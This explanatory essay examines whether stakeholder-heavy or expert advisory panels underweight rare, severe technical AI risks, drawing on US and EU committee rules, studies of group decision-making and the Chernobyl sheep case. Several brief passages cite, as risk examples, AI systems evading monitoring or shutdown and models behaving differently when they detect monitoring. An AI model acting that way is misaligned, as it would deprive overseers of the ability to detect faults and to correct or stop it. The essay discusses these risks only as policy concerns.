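# How the makeup of advisory bodies affects their recognition of technical AI risks

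## Advisory bodies, their members and the risks in question

An advisory body is a committee that a government or international organisation appoints to give advice but not to make decisions. Its members may be university scientists, company executives, trade unionists, campaigners or serving officials. These bodies advise on many subjects, including vaccines and the batteries carried on aircraft. Since 2018, several have advised on artificial intelligence (AI), and their reports influence which of AI's possible harms ministers and regulators hear about.

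Some of the harms that AI researchers fear most have never happened, and many people think they are unlikely. A committee whose members each represent an affected group may have little reason to raise them. A committee of specialists might raise them but overlook the harm that a program does in a benefits office even when it works as intended. Testing either suspicion requires first defining the committees, their members, and what it would mean to give a risk too little weight.

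### What the committees do

In the United States, Congress, presidents and agencies create advisory committees, which may be called task forces, boards, panels or councils. In *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024) counted 1,021 of these committees in the 2023 fiscal year; statutes required 58% of them. Each committee has a charter that defines its mission and duties. A body's mandate is the law, charter or terms of reference that set what it must advise on.

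A stakeholder committee consists of people who represent organisations or interests. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Axes Expert Panels at Historic Clip, Defying Agency Advice* describes one for American fruit and vegetable growers, on which the sales director of a Californian grape supplier pressed the Department of Agriculture about farm workers and market reports. Stakeholders can also advise on technical hazards. On a Transportation Department board, lithium-ion battery sellers and aircraft manufacturers discussed the dangers of the batteries on aircraft.

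An expert committee consists of people the government picks for what they know. A prominent example is the US Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), which recommends who should get which vaccines. Its advice has unusual force. Georgetown CCF's *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee* (2026) explains that several federal statutes tie insurance coverage of vaccines to ACIP's recommendations, so ACIP can change what insurers must pay for even though it has no decision-making power.

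A scientific assessment panel surveys published research, reports what is known and with how much confidence, and usually leaves policy choices to others. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change is the usual model.

Many real committees mix these types. The US government's page *National AI Advisory Committee* lists a senior vice president of Google, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, the director of a trade union federation's technology institute and a Cornell computer scientist. The expert group that the European Commission appointed in 2018 to advise on its AI strategy was also mixed, but the EU's two AI bodies in 2026 keep stakeholders and scientists apart.

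### Who may sit on a US committee

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972, after a House inquiry found that advisory committees had multiplied without any common policy for running them. A Senate report on the bill warned that, without public scrutiny, private interests could use these committees to influence federal decisions. The Act therefore opened their meetings and records to the public and left the final decision on any recommendation to federal officials.

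The *Federal Advisory Committee Act* also regulates membership. A committee must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the functions it performs. Another clause, in the copy of the statute from GSA, the agency that oversees the system, calls for safeguards against inappropriate influence by special interests or the appointing authority. When an agency sets up a committee at its own discretion, it must submit a plan explaining how it will find candidates and which viewpoints it wants. The Act does not, however, tell agencies how to appoint members.

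The more important distinction is the capacity in which a member serves. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (2023) describes three classes of member. Ex officio members serve because of a federal post they hold. Special government employees work for the government for up to 130 days a year. They owe it their own best judgement, free from conflicts of interest, and must file financial disclosures. Representatives speak for an outside body or a recognisable group, such as an industry, a union or environmental organisations. They are expected, under federal ethics guidance, to bring a particular bias, and agencies do not review them for conflicts of interest.

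Agencies have not always kept to this distinction between experts and stakeholders. GAO, which audits agencies for Congress, reported in *Federal Advisory Committees* (2004) that the Departments of Agriculture, Energy and the Interior had appointed most or all of their members as representatives, including people whose job was to give the government expert advice. Those members therefore avoided conflict-of-interest checks. Of the nine departments and agencies examined, only the Environmental Protection Agency consistently gathered enough information to judge its appointees' points of view. The report is more than twenty years old and is weak evidence of current practice, but it gives good reason not to infer a member's expertise from their legal classification.

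Courts had read "fairly balanced" in the Federal Advisory Committee Act as giving agencies broad discretion, but a ruling in March 2026 was much stricter. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices and named replacements. Judge Brian Murphy found that the new committee probably breached the Act because only 6 of its 15 members appeared to have meaningful experience with vaccines. According to Georgetown CCF's account of the ruling, a committee of non-experts cannot represent a fair balance of views within the relevant scientific community.

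If higher courts accept that reading, it could be used to challenge a US committee on dangerous AI capabilities that had no members able to assess them. But the ruling is preliminary, and its remedy is in doubt. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) describes a hearing on 6 October at which the chief appeals judge said the order did not explain why the law allowed Murphy to block the appointees. The government had chosen not to appeal other parts of the ruling.

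An administration can also close a committee that the Act covers, or seek advice from a group that it says the Act does not cover. By Bloomberg Law's count, the Trump administration eliminated about 160 committees in 2025, including the battery board. These were roughly 15% of the total, and almost a third were closed against the advice of the agencies responsible. The National Institutes of Health moved much of the work of its closed boards to panels that the Act does not cover. Courts can reject an administration's claim that a group lies outside the Act. Bloomberg Law's *Climate Working Group Violated Federal Law, Court Declares* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a federal judge held that a climate group at the Energy Department was an advisory committee and that the department had acted unlawfully in assembling it.

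### The EU's five types of member

The European Commission, the EU's executive, calls its advisory bodies expert groups, whoever sits on them. Its *horizontal rules on the creation and operation of Commission expert groups* (2016) sort members into five types. Type A members are individuals who sit in a personal capacity and must act independently and in the public interest. Type B members are individuals who represent an interest that several stakeholders share. Type C members are organisations, Type D members are authorities of EU member states, and Type E members are other public bodies, such as EU agencies and international organisations.

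| Capacity in which a member sits | United States | European Union | Conflict-of-interest check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a personal, independent judgement | Special government employee | Type A | Financial disclosure (US); declaration of interests (EU) |
| Speaks for an interest or an organisation | Representative | Type B or Type C | None in either system |
| Speaks or sits for a public authority | Ex officio member | Type D or Type E | Rules for federal employees (US); no declaration (EU) |

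Both systems rest on the reasoning that people who openly represent an interest need no screening, while those who claim independence have to show it. Under the EU rules, however, officials who find that a Type A applicant has a conflict of interest may reject the applicant, bar them from certain discussions, or appoint them as a Type B member instead. The same scientist can thus enter a group as an independent expert or as the representative of an interest.

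Type C is also mixed, covering companies, trade unions and campaign groups as well as universities and research institutes. A simple count by type would therefore group a university's delegate with a lobbyist.

For that reason the term "stakeholder-heavy panel" needs a definition that goes beyond official labels. Here it means a body in which at least half the members either speak for an organisation or interest, or hold posts in organisations that the advice affects. An independent expert is someone appointed in a personal capacity for specialist knowledge. Under this definition, the co-founder of an AI company counts as a stakeholder, even though they may know more about the newest models than most professors do. Counting posts therefore measures whose interests are represented and is only a rough guide to what members understand.

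Commission departments also control much of how a group works. They normally supply the secretariat, the staff who prepare papers, arrange evidence and often draft a body's text. A group acts at the department's request or with its agreement. Groups adopt their reports by consensus "in principle", but they may vote, and members who are outvoted or abstain can attach their reasons. This is less demanding than a strict consensus rule, under which a text passes only if no member maintains an objection.

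A stakeholder body's mandate can tightly limit what it discusses. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 28 April 2026 establishing the Simplification Platform* (2026) sets up a body to suggest ways of cutting regulatory burdens. Up to 15 people who represent shared interests sit on it with public authorities and two EU consultative bodies. The Commission submits the draft agenda, and the platform will not normally take up topics that need technical or scientific analysis outside its remit. If its members never mentioned a technical danger, that would be very weak evidence of how seriously they took it.

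### Technical AI risks and institutional harms

A technical AI risk arises from what an AI system can do or how it behaves. One example is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop a system, perhaps because it has learned to evade the monitoring that would reveal a fault. Another is help with building weapons. For example, a model might give an untrained person the steps they are missing to produce a dangerous pathogen. The danger here comes from the system's ability, and the system may be obeying its user perfectly.

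Other harms come mainly from how institutions use a system that works. For example, a welfare office might buy an accurate program for ranking claims by the chance of fraud, then stop payment to everyone near the top of the list and offer no appeal. Those claimants need a right to a hearing or a change in the office's practices, and better engineering would do little for them. Technical risks call for other remedies, such as testing before release, safeguards against misuse, or a decision not to release a model.

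Many cases fall on the border between technical and institutional risk. If a recruitment model marks down women because of its training data, the model has a technical defect, and an employer who relies on it without checking has made an institutional mistake. It is sensible to classify such cases by their main cause, or as both when both are central. Technical risks can be common and usually modest, such as chatbots inventing legal citations, and an institutional harm can be extremely grave, as it would be if a government used obedient AI systems to abolish elections. The dispute about committees centres on technical risks that are also low-probability, high-severity risks, which people judge unlikely in a given period but which would cause very large harm. Some researchers reject the "low-probability" label for loss of control, which they consider quite likely.

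### Underweighting, with numbers

A panel underweights a risk when it gives the risk less attention than its probability and severity warrant on the evidence available at the time. A panel that overlooked a danger nobody could have known about therefore did not underweight it.

An invented example shows how the error can arise. Risk A has a 90% chance each year of causing 100 units of harm. Its expected harm, the probability multiplied by the size of the harm, is 0.9 × 100 = 90 units a year. Risk B has a 0.1% chance each year of causing 1,000,000 units, so its expected harm is 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 units a year. By this measure, B deserves about eleven times as much concern as A.

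If a panel adopts the reasonable-sounding rule of listing only risks with a yearly likelihood above 1%, it leaves out B. The remaining list covers 90 of the 1,090 expected units, or about 8%. The panel can omit B without anyone arguing, or even thinking, that it is unimportant.

The choice of period also affects whether a panel includes B. The chance that B happens at least once in *n* years is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is just under 1% over ten years and about 1.5% over fifteen. With the same cut-off, a panel would narrowly exclude B if it looked ten years ahead but include it if it looked fifteen years ahead.

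This arithmetic depends on knowing the 0.1%, but nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe in the way that an insurer knows the frequency of house fires. There is no record of past AI catastrophes to count. The systems also change quickly, so an estimate for one generation of models may not hold for the next. A laboratory test can show that a model answers questions about pathogens well, but estimating the yearly chance of an attack also requires guesses about who would try, what else they would need and whether safeguards would stop them. And if warnings lead developers to take precautions, a decade without a catastrophe is weak evidence that the warnings were wrong.

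Disagreements about such guesses matter much only when they are large. If B's chance is 0.001% a year instead of 0.1%, its expected harm falls to 10 units and A should come first. The two risks have equal expected harm when B's chance is 0.009%. Two well-informed people whose estimates differ by a factor of a hundred can therefore rank the two risks in opposite orders without either making a mistake in reasoning.

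Critics of the formula object that if a harm is large enough, a largely invented probability can outweigh everything a committee knows about the present. Defenders answer that refusing to estimate also sets a weight, usually zero, because a risk without a number tends to be left off a ranked list. Both points have force, and they make it hard to prove from a ranking alone that a committee has underweighted a risk. Better evidence would be a report that omits a danger within its mandate that published research had already described, or one that ranks a danger low without giving a reason.

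### A scale for comparing documents

Because the correct weight for a risk is in dispute, it helps to measure only how far a document goes in dealing with that risk. The five-grade recognition scale below was made for this comparison and is not an established measure. Its examples, all on loss of control, are invented.

| Grade | What the document does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Does not refer to the risk | A chapter on AI safety covers only privacy and bias |
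| Mentioned | Names the risk without developing it | "Loss of human control" appears in a list of concerns |
| Explained | Describes how the harm could come about | A passage sets out how a system might evade shutdown |
| Assessed | Weighs likelihood, severity or the strength of the evidence | The text reviews test results and reports how far experts disagree |
| Made the subject of a recommendation | Asks someone to act on the risk | The panel urges regulators to require shutdown tests before release |

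Each document gets the grade of its highest-graded passage. This keeps grading simple, but a report that recommends action on a risk it never assessed would still get the top grade, and long documents have more chances to score well than short ones. A second reader might also disagree about whether a passage only mentions a risk or explains it.

A more basic limit is that the scale grades only the final text, which is also shaped by staff who draft it and officials who set the terms. A panel could be graded "absent" on a risk because it never thought of it, because it discussed it for a day and cut the paragraph, or because its mandate excluded it. A high grade does not show that the panel gave the risk the right weight, since a document can recommend action on a danger that deserves less attention. Linking a grade to membership requires minutes, drafts, members' accounts or a comparison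 with a differently composed body that had a similar task.

### The positions in dispute

Critics of stakeholder-heavy panels argue that members who answer to an employer or a constituency report the harms their side already experiences and give too little weight to rare, severe technical risks. Defenders of broad membership argue that workers, consumers and affected communities notice harms that specialists miss. Sceptics of expert committees argue that scientists also understate severe outcomes, so replacing stakeholders with experts would not solve the problem. Others argue that the risks a body recognises depend more on its mandate, its secretariat and who controls its agenda than on who its members are.

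## The case that stakeholder panels underweight rare, severe risks

Critics argue that stakeholder-heavy panels underweight rare, severe risks for four reasons. Some members represent organisations that would lose money or freedom if the panel took such a risk seriously. No member represents the people a rare catastrophe would harm, because those people have not organised. The one or two members who understand the technical danger may fail to get it properly discussed. And a panel that needs everyone's agreement tends to drop whatever remains in dispute.

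Any of these four could weaken a warning, so the critics need to show only that at least one is worse on stakeholder panels than on panels of experts, which is harder than it sounds.

### Members with something to lose

Suppose a panel concludes that some AI models could help an untrained person make a dangerous pathogen. A government that accepts this has good reason to require tests before release or to hold developers liable for misuse. A developer's representative on the panel can foresee this. Without lying, the representative can ask for stronger evidence, propose milder wording, or steer the discussion to a subject where the company has less at stake.

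Political scientists call the extreme version of this regulatory capture. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a policy outcome against the public interest that industry causes by influencing policymakers. By that definition, a company that persuades a panel of something true and useful has not captured it. To find out which kinds of influence matter in US AI policy, Wei's team held 17 interviews in early 2024 with specialists from government, research and civil society, most of them based in the United States. The team did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time.

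In 15 of the interviews, experts named agenda-setting, or influencing which problems policymakers discuss. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence through academia in 10, and the selective release or withholding of information in 9. An expert at a British think tank described workshops where companies help frame which AI harms count as salient. Another interviewee said industry figures present engineers as people who understand AI too well to fear it. Both tactics could work inside an advisory committee, particularly one whose other members cannot judge the technical claims themselves.

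These numbers measure informed people's beliefs about influence. The sample was small and partly chosen for convenience, and the interviews did not test whether any channel had changed a policy. Most of the experts did not think industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. They worried mainly that the US would end up with weak rules or none.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) counted cases instead of opinions. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, they listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common kinds were attempts to control how people talk about AI (often by claiming that regulation stifles innovation) and breaches or contentious readings of existing law. According to their summary, the articles came from the time of the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. Journalists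 were likely to be writing about lobbying then, so the count is weak evidence about ordinary committee work. The researchers also did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, studied something closer to the evidence that a panel receives: 2,664 comments that organisations and individuals sent to US federal agencies about 40 proposed rules and requests for information on AI. At equal length, universities gave 2.4 times as many citations as businesses, civil society organisations 2.3 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. These figures count against the idea that businesses win arguments by overwhelming officials with technical material, since their comments would then be expected to cite the most sources.

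That finding counts against the simplest account of industry and information. It does not rule out undue industry influence, because companies have large advantages in lobbying, media coverage and congressional testimony, as Tran and colleagues point out. They also counted citations regardless of which risk a comment discussed. For advisory bodies, the finding suggests that a panel relying on company members for evidence may get less of it.

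None of this evidence comes from inside an advisory committee. Studies of how drug committees vote come closer, and the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has described industry pressure within the EU's 2018 expert group.

Stakeholders' interests differ, which weakens the claim about interests. A large AI company might welcome strict safety rules that a smaller rival could not afford to follow. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) makes the related argument that lawmakers who rush to protect the public from new technology may invite capture, because they depend on the dominant companies for expertise. Wei and colleagues' 2024 interviews offer little support for this. Only three of the experts they interviewed raised market competition, and two of those doubted that AI companies were using regulation to keep rivals out.

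*Brainrot* (2026), a paper on deskilling and addiction as neglected AI risks, traces the current priorities of AI safety to corporate initiatives and technical research. If that is right, company members might steer a panel towards dramatic technical dangers and away from everyday harms, the opposite of what the critics expect.

Both accounts could be true, because naming a risk does a company little harm. A company may let a report mention loss of control, or even explain it, but resist a recommendation that regulators test whether its models evade shutdown. Members with a stake in the outcome would then do most of their damage at the top of the recognition scale, where panels recommend action, and something else would have to explain why a panel doesn't mention a risk at all.

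### A risk without a constituency

Most harms that come before a stakeholder panel are raised by groups representing the people affected. Unions speak for workers whose employers monitor them with AI, and charities speak for benefit claimants whom a program has wrongly flagged. The people who would die in an engineered pandemic ten years from now have no such group, because they do not know they would be among the victims.

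Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, theorizes that societies neglect rare, severe risks because they have no experience of such catastrophes to learn from. In a tragedy of the commons such as overfishing, each crew gains by catching more until the fish run out, but societies can watch the stocks fall and learn to agree on limits.

Wiener identifies three causes of neglect. The first is the unavailability heuristic. People judge a danger by how easily they can recall examples, and nobody can recall an event that has never happened. The second is mass numbing, in which concern fails to keep pace with the number of victims, so a threat to a billion people does not feel a thousand times worse than a threat to a million. The third is underdeterrence, in which the prospect of punishment does too little to restrain whoever creates the risk. A company cannot pay out more than it owns,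 and a severe enough catastrophe might destroy the courts where it could be sued.

Wiener's theory is about society at large. Critics who apply it to stakeholder panels must also assume that members bring their constituents' priorities with them, which is plausible because representing constituents is their role. Wiener also claims that the public worries more than experts do about dangers people have experienced and remember vividly, while experts worry more about rare catastrophes. If so, a panel that perfectly mirrored public concern would give rare catastrophic risks less attention than a panel of experts would.

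However, people can also overreact to rare dangers. In *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, Sunstein and Zeckhauser argue that judging risks by remembered examples can also lead people to take excessive precautions, and that most research has focused too much on cases where people do nothing. Kuran and Sunstein describe how activists can set off a cascade of alarm, as people adopt a belief partly because others seem to hold it and partly to stay socially acceptable. *High impact low probability events*, a review of the research, finds that people often ignore such events before they happen and overestimate the danger afterwards. If panels follow this pattern, they would understate the risk before any AI catastrophe and overstate it just after one, and when a panel met might matter more than who was on it.

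Rare AI risks also have some advocates. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge exists to study dangers of this kind, and its *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* records a public lecture by Wiener. Campaign groups now press governments about loss of control. This constituency is still small, and researchers and their funders make up much of it. It gets a seat on a panel only if the officials who choose the members consider it a stakeholder.

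### What only one member knows

Psychologists' experiments on small groups suggest that when only one member knows something important, that person often fails to tell the others, or the group fails to give it enough weight. For example, a computer scientist on a twelve-person panel may be the only member who has seen tests in which AI models behaved differently when they detected monitoring. The scientist may not mention the tests, or the panel may hear about them and still not take the danger more seriously.

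The experiments use a hidden profile, a set of facts that favours one option overall, which the experimenters divide so that each person's share favours another. Suppose three people are choosing between options A and B, with seven facts in favour of A and four in favour of B, all equally important. Everyone knows all four facts for B, but each person knows only three of the facts for A, one that everyone knows and two that nobody else knows. Each person therefore starts out preferring B by four facts to three, although the group's combined facts favour A by seven to four.

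*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) reports an experiment on this principle. Students read about three candidates for student president and then met in groups of four to choose one. Candidate A's full profile had eight good points, four bad and four neutral, while B's and C's each had four good, four bad and eight neutral.

In 18 of the groups, every member read all the information, and 83% of these groups chose A. In 38 other groups, each member read only two of A's eight good points but all four of its bad ones, along with descriptions that made one or both of the rivals look better than they were. Only 18% of these groups chose A, even though they had all the information between them and Stasser and Titus had warned the students that others might know things they did not.

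Discussion did not correct the bias. Among students whose information consistently favoured B, support for B rose from 61% before the meeting to 75% afterwards, while support for A fell from 25% to 20%.

Stasser and Titus give two causes. People argue for the option they already prefer, and a fact is more likely to come up when many members know it. In a hypothetical panel of twelve where each member has a 20% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to one member has a 20% chance of coming up, while a fact known to all twelve has a 93% chance (1 − 0.8¹²).

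A 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies from 25 years of research. According to the summary in *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021), groups that pooled more of the facts known to only one member made better decisions, with a correlation of 0.56, which is large by the standards of psychology. Groups that focused their discussion on such facts also did better, but the correlation was only 0.25. Squaring these correlations shows that pooling statistically accounts for about 31% of the variation in decision quality, and focus for about 6%. These correlations alone cannot show that pooling causes better decisions.

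More talk does not seem to help. The Psychologist reported on another meta-analysis, by Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, of 72 studies and 4,795 groups. It found that groups that talked more tended to share less of what only some members knew. A lack of motivation is not the whole explanation either. In the experiment in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, members had the same goals and a financial incentive to choose well, but most groups still chose the inferior option.

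The argument so far applies to any committee whose members know different things, including a scientific panel with only one virologist. Stakeholder panels may differ in that representatives often arrive with a position. Nicholson and colleagues describe an experiment in which 40% of groups found the best option when they exchanged facts before preferences, but only 7% did when they began with preferences. In another experiment, each member of a three-person group had to argue for a different candidate, much as stakeholder members argue for different interests. These groups shared more of the information scattered among their members, but their decisions were no better. So even if the computer scientist's test results are shared, the panel might not make a better decision.

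A real panel has advantages over a group of four students. It may meet for months, it circulates papers, and its members usually know who the specialists are. According to the same review of remedies, groups exchanged more information and made better decisions when experimenters made clear which members knew what. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, in *Group composition and decision making*, found that groups containing people who already knew each other were better than groups of strangers at solving a crime from scattered clues. These are good reasons not to apply the 18% figure to government committees.

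*Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* suggests that groups may overlook less information when they believe their problem has a demonstrably correct answer. Encouraging that belief is a less promising remedy for panels estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe, because they have little reason to think such an answer exists.

In the 1985 experiment, seven groups with scattered information did choose A, and by chance all seven had started with at least two members who favoured it. Seven groups is a small sample, but the result suggests that appointing a second technical specialist could make more difference than briefing the first one better.

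### The effect of consensus

Under a strict consensus rule, one persistent objector can keep a warning out of the text even if it survives discussion. If each member independently has a 2% chance of blocking a passage, the chance that nobody on a panel of *n* members blocks it is 0.98ⁿ. If each member's chance is 5%, it is 0.95ⁿ.

| Number of members | Chance the passage survives if each member has a 2% chance of blocking it | Chance if each has a 5% chance |
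|---|---|---|
| 12 | 78% | 54% |
| 25 | 60% | 28% |
| 52 | 35% | 7% |

The EU's 2018 expert group had 52 members. If a panel of that size needed every member's agreement to keep a passage, it would probably drop the passage even if each member independently had a 98% chance of accepting it.

This calculation does not depend on who the members are. A panel of fifty-two professors, each with the same 2% chance of objecting, would drop the passage just as often, and either kind of panel would almost never drop it under majority vote. The calculation is an argument against large panels with strict consensus rules. It counts against stakeholder panels only if they are larger than expert panels, use stricter rules, or have members who object more readily.

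Interests could make some members object more readily. If one member of the panel of twelve works for a company that the passage would hurt, and has a 50% chance of blocking it, the passage's chance of survival falls from 78% to 40%, even though the other eleven members have not changed their views. The same member would have little effect under majority voting, so the critics' argument about interests is much stronger for bodies that require consensus.

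The calculation also assumes that members object independently. They often will not, because companies in the same industry tend to dislike the same sentences. If 52 members formed 12 blocs, and each bloc had a 2% chance of objecting, the passage would survive 78% of the time, the same as in a panel of 12 independent members.

Members also bargain, and may soften a passage instead of deleting it, reducing a recommendation to a mention. Since consensus gives everyone a veto, a specialist who fears loss of control can also refuse to sign a report that omits that risk. This veto is harder to use, because holding up a whole report loses a member more goodwill than striking out a paragraph, but a determined member could use it to keep a warning that most of the panel thought excessive.

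Experimental evidence on this point is thin. In a 2001 hidden-profile experiment cited by Nicholson and colleagues, groups with a norm of independent, critical thought outperformed groups with a norm of consensus. These norms concern how people talk to each other, and a body could encourage frank discussion while formally requiring everyone to agree. Some bodies, such as the European Commission's expert groups, do not apply that requirement strictly.

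### What the position predicts

The critics' main prediction is that, among bodies with similar mandates at about the same time, stakeholder-heavy panels will score lower than expert panels on the recognition scale for loss of control and help with weapons. They expect a smaller gap for familiar harms, such as biased recruitment tools. This difference matters because a panel that treats every subject thinly may just have had too few pages or too little time.

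Each possible cause of the gap would also produce a different pattern. If members' interests cause it, the gap should be widest for recommendations, and warnings should shrink between drafts after objections from members whose organisations stood to lose. If the gap arises because too few members understand the technology, panels with several technical specialists should do better than panels with one, even when companies hold just as many seats. If consensus causes it, large expert panels that decide by consensus should lose their warnings too.

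A stakeholder-heavy panel that assessed loss of control and recommended action would be a counterexample to the critics' claim, and several such panels would be hard to dismiss. An expert panel with a similar mandate that ignored published evidence of the risk would also count against the claim. The strongest evidence against it would be a body that replaced its stakeholders with independent experts, kept the same mandate and secretariat, and still treated severe risks exactly as before.

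## The case that broad panels see harms that specialists miss

Defenders of broad membership argue that deciding how much a risk matters always involves value choices, and that scientific training gives nobody special authority over those choices. They therefore disagree with critics of stakeholder panels, who tend to treat the specialists' view of a risk as correct and any departure from it as an error. People who work with a system, or live with its decisions, know ways it fails that its designers have never seen. Many defenders add that harms already happening to identifiable people should come before catastrophes that remain speculative.

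Someone could accept the points about values and experience, which concern who should sit on a panel, but reject the point about priorities, which concerns what the panel should conclude. Only the point about priorities directly conflicts with the critics' worry about severe technical risks.

### Value choices in technical advice

In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), Sheila Jasanoff, who studies how governments use science, examined the scientific advisers of two US regulators, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Food and Drug Administration. According to her summary, *Expertise and Regulatory Science*, a key insight of the book is that the process of giving advice itself settles the line between science and policy, which people often picture as fixed.

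In its early years, the EPA had to estimate the harm from small doses of pollutants that were known to injure people at larger ones. *Science, Politics, and the Renegotiation of Expertise at EPA* (Jasanoff, 1992) explains that the agency often had to choose between methods before researchers had agreed on any. Suppose a chemical gives tumours to 10% of rats at a dose of 100 units, and people receive 1 unit. If the risk falls in proportion to the dose, 1,000 in every million people will develop tumours, but if doses below 5 units are harmless, nobody will. When the rat data fit both assumptions, the agency has to decide whether it would rather risk restricting a harmless chemical or allowing one that causes tumours.

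The lead industry disputed even what counted as harm. It argued in court that the EPA should count only "clearly harmful" effects when setting its standards, and in 1980 the judges disagreed.

An AI panel faces similar choices. If a model answers questions about pathogens well, but nobody knows whether a novice could use the answers, the panel must decide how much evidence to require before it issues a warning. This supports the claim that panels cannot avoid value judgments, but it gives no reason to put present harms first, since a panel could just as well choose to be cautious about catastrophe.

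In *Fairly Balanced* (2008), the political theorist Mark Brown applies the same idea to committee membership. He argues that US officials follow a double standard, judging experts by professional competence and representatives by political interests. In a 1999 case, mine owners complained that a board reviewing a study of diesel exhaust had nobody who understood diesel processes. The court replied that reviewing the study required only "expertise in the scientific method" and called the task politically neutral. Brown objects that social values and assumptions affect scientific review too.

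Brown also describes a case about people with a direct stake in a panel's work. In 1983 the National Anti-Hunger Coalition sued for a place on President Reagan's commission on government costs, claiming that nearly all the commissioners were corporate executives. A court first refused because the commission's task was narrow, but it reversed itself months later because the commission had begun to address particular benefits that the coalition's members received.

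Brown would choose every member for their perspective, meaning the questions and knowledge they bring from social experience or professional training. For example, treating cancer requires technical expertise, but understanding what it is like to have it requires a patient's perspective. People with relevant experience may correct the blind spots that specialists and long-serving lobbyists develop.

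This argument supports breadth but gives little support to a panel made up largely of stakeholders. Brown's model is the US National Academy of Sciences, which may appoint someone for their knowledge of industry but expects them to exercise independent judgement. A member who takes instructions from a trade association would not qualify. Brown did not measure whether broader committees identify more harms, so the evidence for that has to come from examples.

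### The Cumbrian sheep farmers

The best-known example began in early May 1986, when thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the British uplands. Scientists and politicians said the effects would be negligible, but on 13 May lamb from the Cumbrian fells in north-west England tested at 1,500 becquerels of radioactivity per kilogram, above the limit of 1,000. On 20 June the Ministry of Agriculture banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria and north Wales for three weeks. The first restrictions across the country covered nearly 9,800 farms and about 4.3 million sheep, according to figures in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (Nisbet, 2026).

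A three-week ban seemed long enough. The concentration of caesium in a lamb halves about every 12 days, but only if the lamb stops eating contaminated grass. At that rate, 1,500 becquerels would fall to about 446 after 21 days. The scientists expected the soil to bind the caesium, as research on lowland clay had shown. But caesium stays mobile in the acid, peaty soil of the fells, so plants took it up again and the sheep ate them. On 24 July the government made the ban indefinite.

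The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed hill farmers who lived through this. In *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), he reports that scientists kept advising farmers to hold on to their sheep because, they said, levels would soon drop. Farmers who did so had extra costs, and some lost compensation because they had not sold within the required period.

The farmers knew much that the officials did not. Officials suggested keeping lambs longer on the cleaner grass in the valleys. Hill farms have very little valley grass, and one farmer said the extra grazing would reduce it "to a desert in days", which would also damage the next year's breeding. Another official expected contamination to fall once the sheep were eating imported fodder such as straw, but the farmer who recounted this had never known a sheep to eat straw.

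The scientists also tested whether spreading bentonite, a clay mineral that binds caesium, would keep the caesium out of the sheep. They fenced sheep into plots treated with different amounts. Farmers warned that animals used to roaming the open fell would lose condition behind fences and ruin the results. Wynne reports that the scientists ignored them and later quietly abandoned the experiments for the reason the farmers had given. At least one trial of bentonite on pasture was published, though. *The effect of treating pastures with bentonite on the transfer of 137Cs* (Beresford, Lamb and colleagues, 1989) describes a trial of single and repeated applications. It may not have been the work the farmers had criticised, but it is a reason not to conclude that all the bentonite research failed.

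Many farmers also suspected that some of the caesium came from Sellafield, the nuclear site on the nearby coast. Scientists told them that the mixture of isotopes proved otherwise. The ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134 was about two to one in Chernobyl fallout and about ten to one in a typical Sellafield sample. The farmers remembered the secrecy after a reactor fire at the site in 1957, and they noticed that officials could not show them any measurements from the fells before 1986. Officials later conceded that only about half of the caesium came from Chernobyl. The rest came from sources including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. The farmers were right to doubt the official account, although this did not make Sellafield the main source.

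### Which knowledge was missing

The lesson for committees depends on who could have corrected each mistake. Farmers could have corrected the advice on grazing and the design of the fenced trial. But the three-week forecast was wrong because it misjudged how caesium behaves in peat, and Wynne does not credit the farmers with knowing that. Some ecologists told his team that they had known and had warned the government, but that physicists' ways of thinking dominated official advice. If they remember correctly, the forecast failed for lack of a different kind of specialist, and a panel of farmers and physicists might have made the same mistake.

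Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, object to calling the farmers "lay experts", because the farmers were simply experts without certificates, and such people form small specialist groups instead of being spread through the population. In their view, the farmers' knowledge should have been combined with the scientists', which required at least one side to understand the other well enough. They suggest that a sympathetic scientist, perhaps from Greenpeace, might have put the farmers' case in terms the officials would accept.

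On this view, a seat for "the public" would achieve little. For a panel on AI in welfare offices, the equivalent of a hill farmer is a caseworker who has used the fraud-ranking program for two years, or a claimant who has fought one of its decisions. The policy director of a national charity may know such people well, or may mainly know what the charity wants from ministers. Stakeholder status is therefore a poor guide to this kind of knowledge, as it is to technical knowledge.

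The later history of the sheep controls gives weaker support for consultation. Farmers, local officials and independent scientists gradually learned to work together, and Nisbet credits this with restoring the farmers' dignity and keeping consumers' confidence. But for twenty years the process overwhelmingly favoured keeping the existing scheme, under which inspectors checked every sheep from a restricted area before sale or slaughter. Many farmers and other parties rejected the alternatives, partly to protect the reputation of upland lamb. Meanwhile, officials kept the emergency limit without questioning it.

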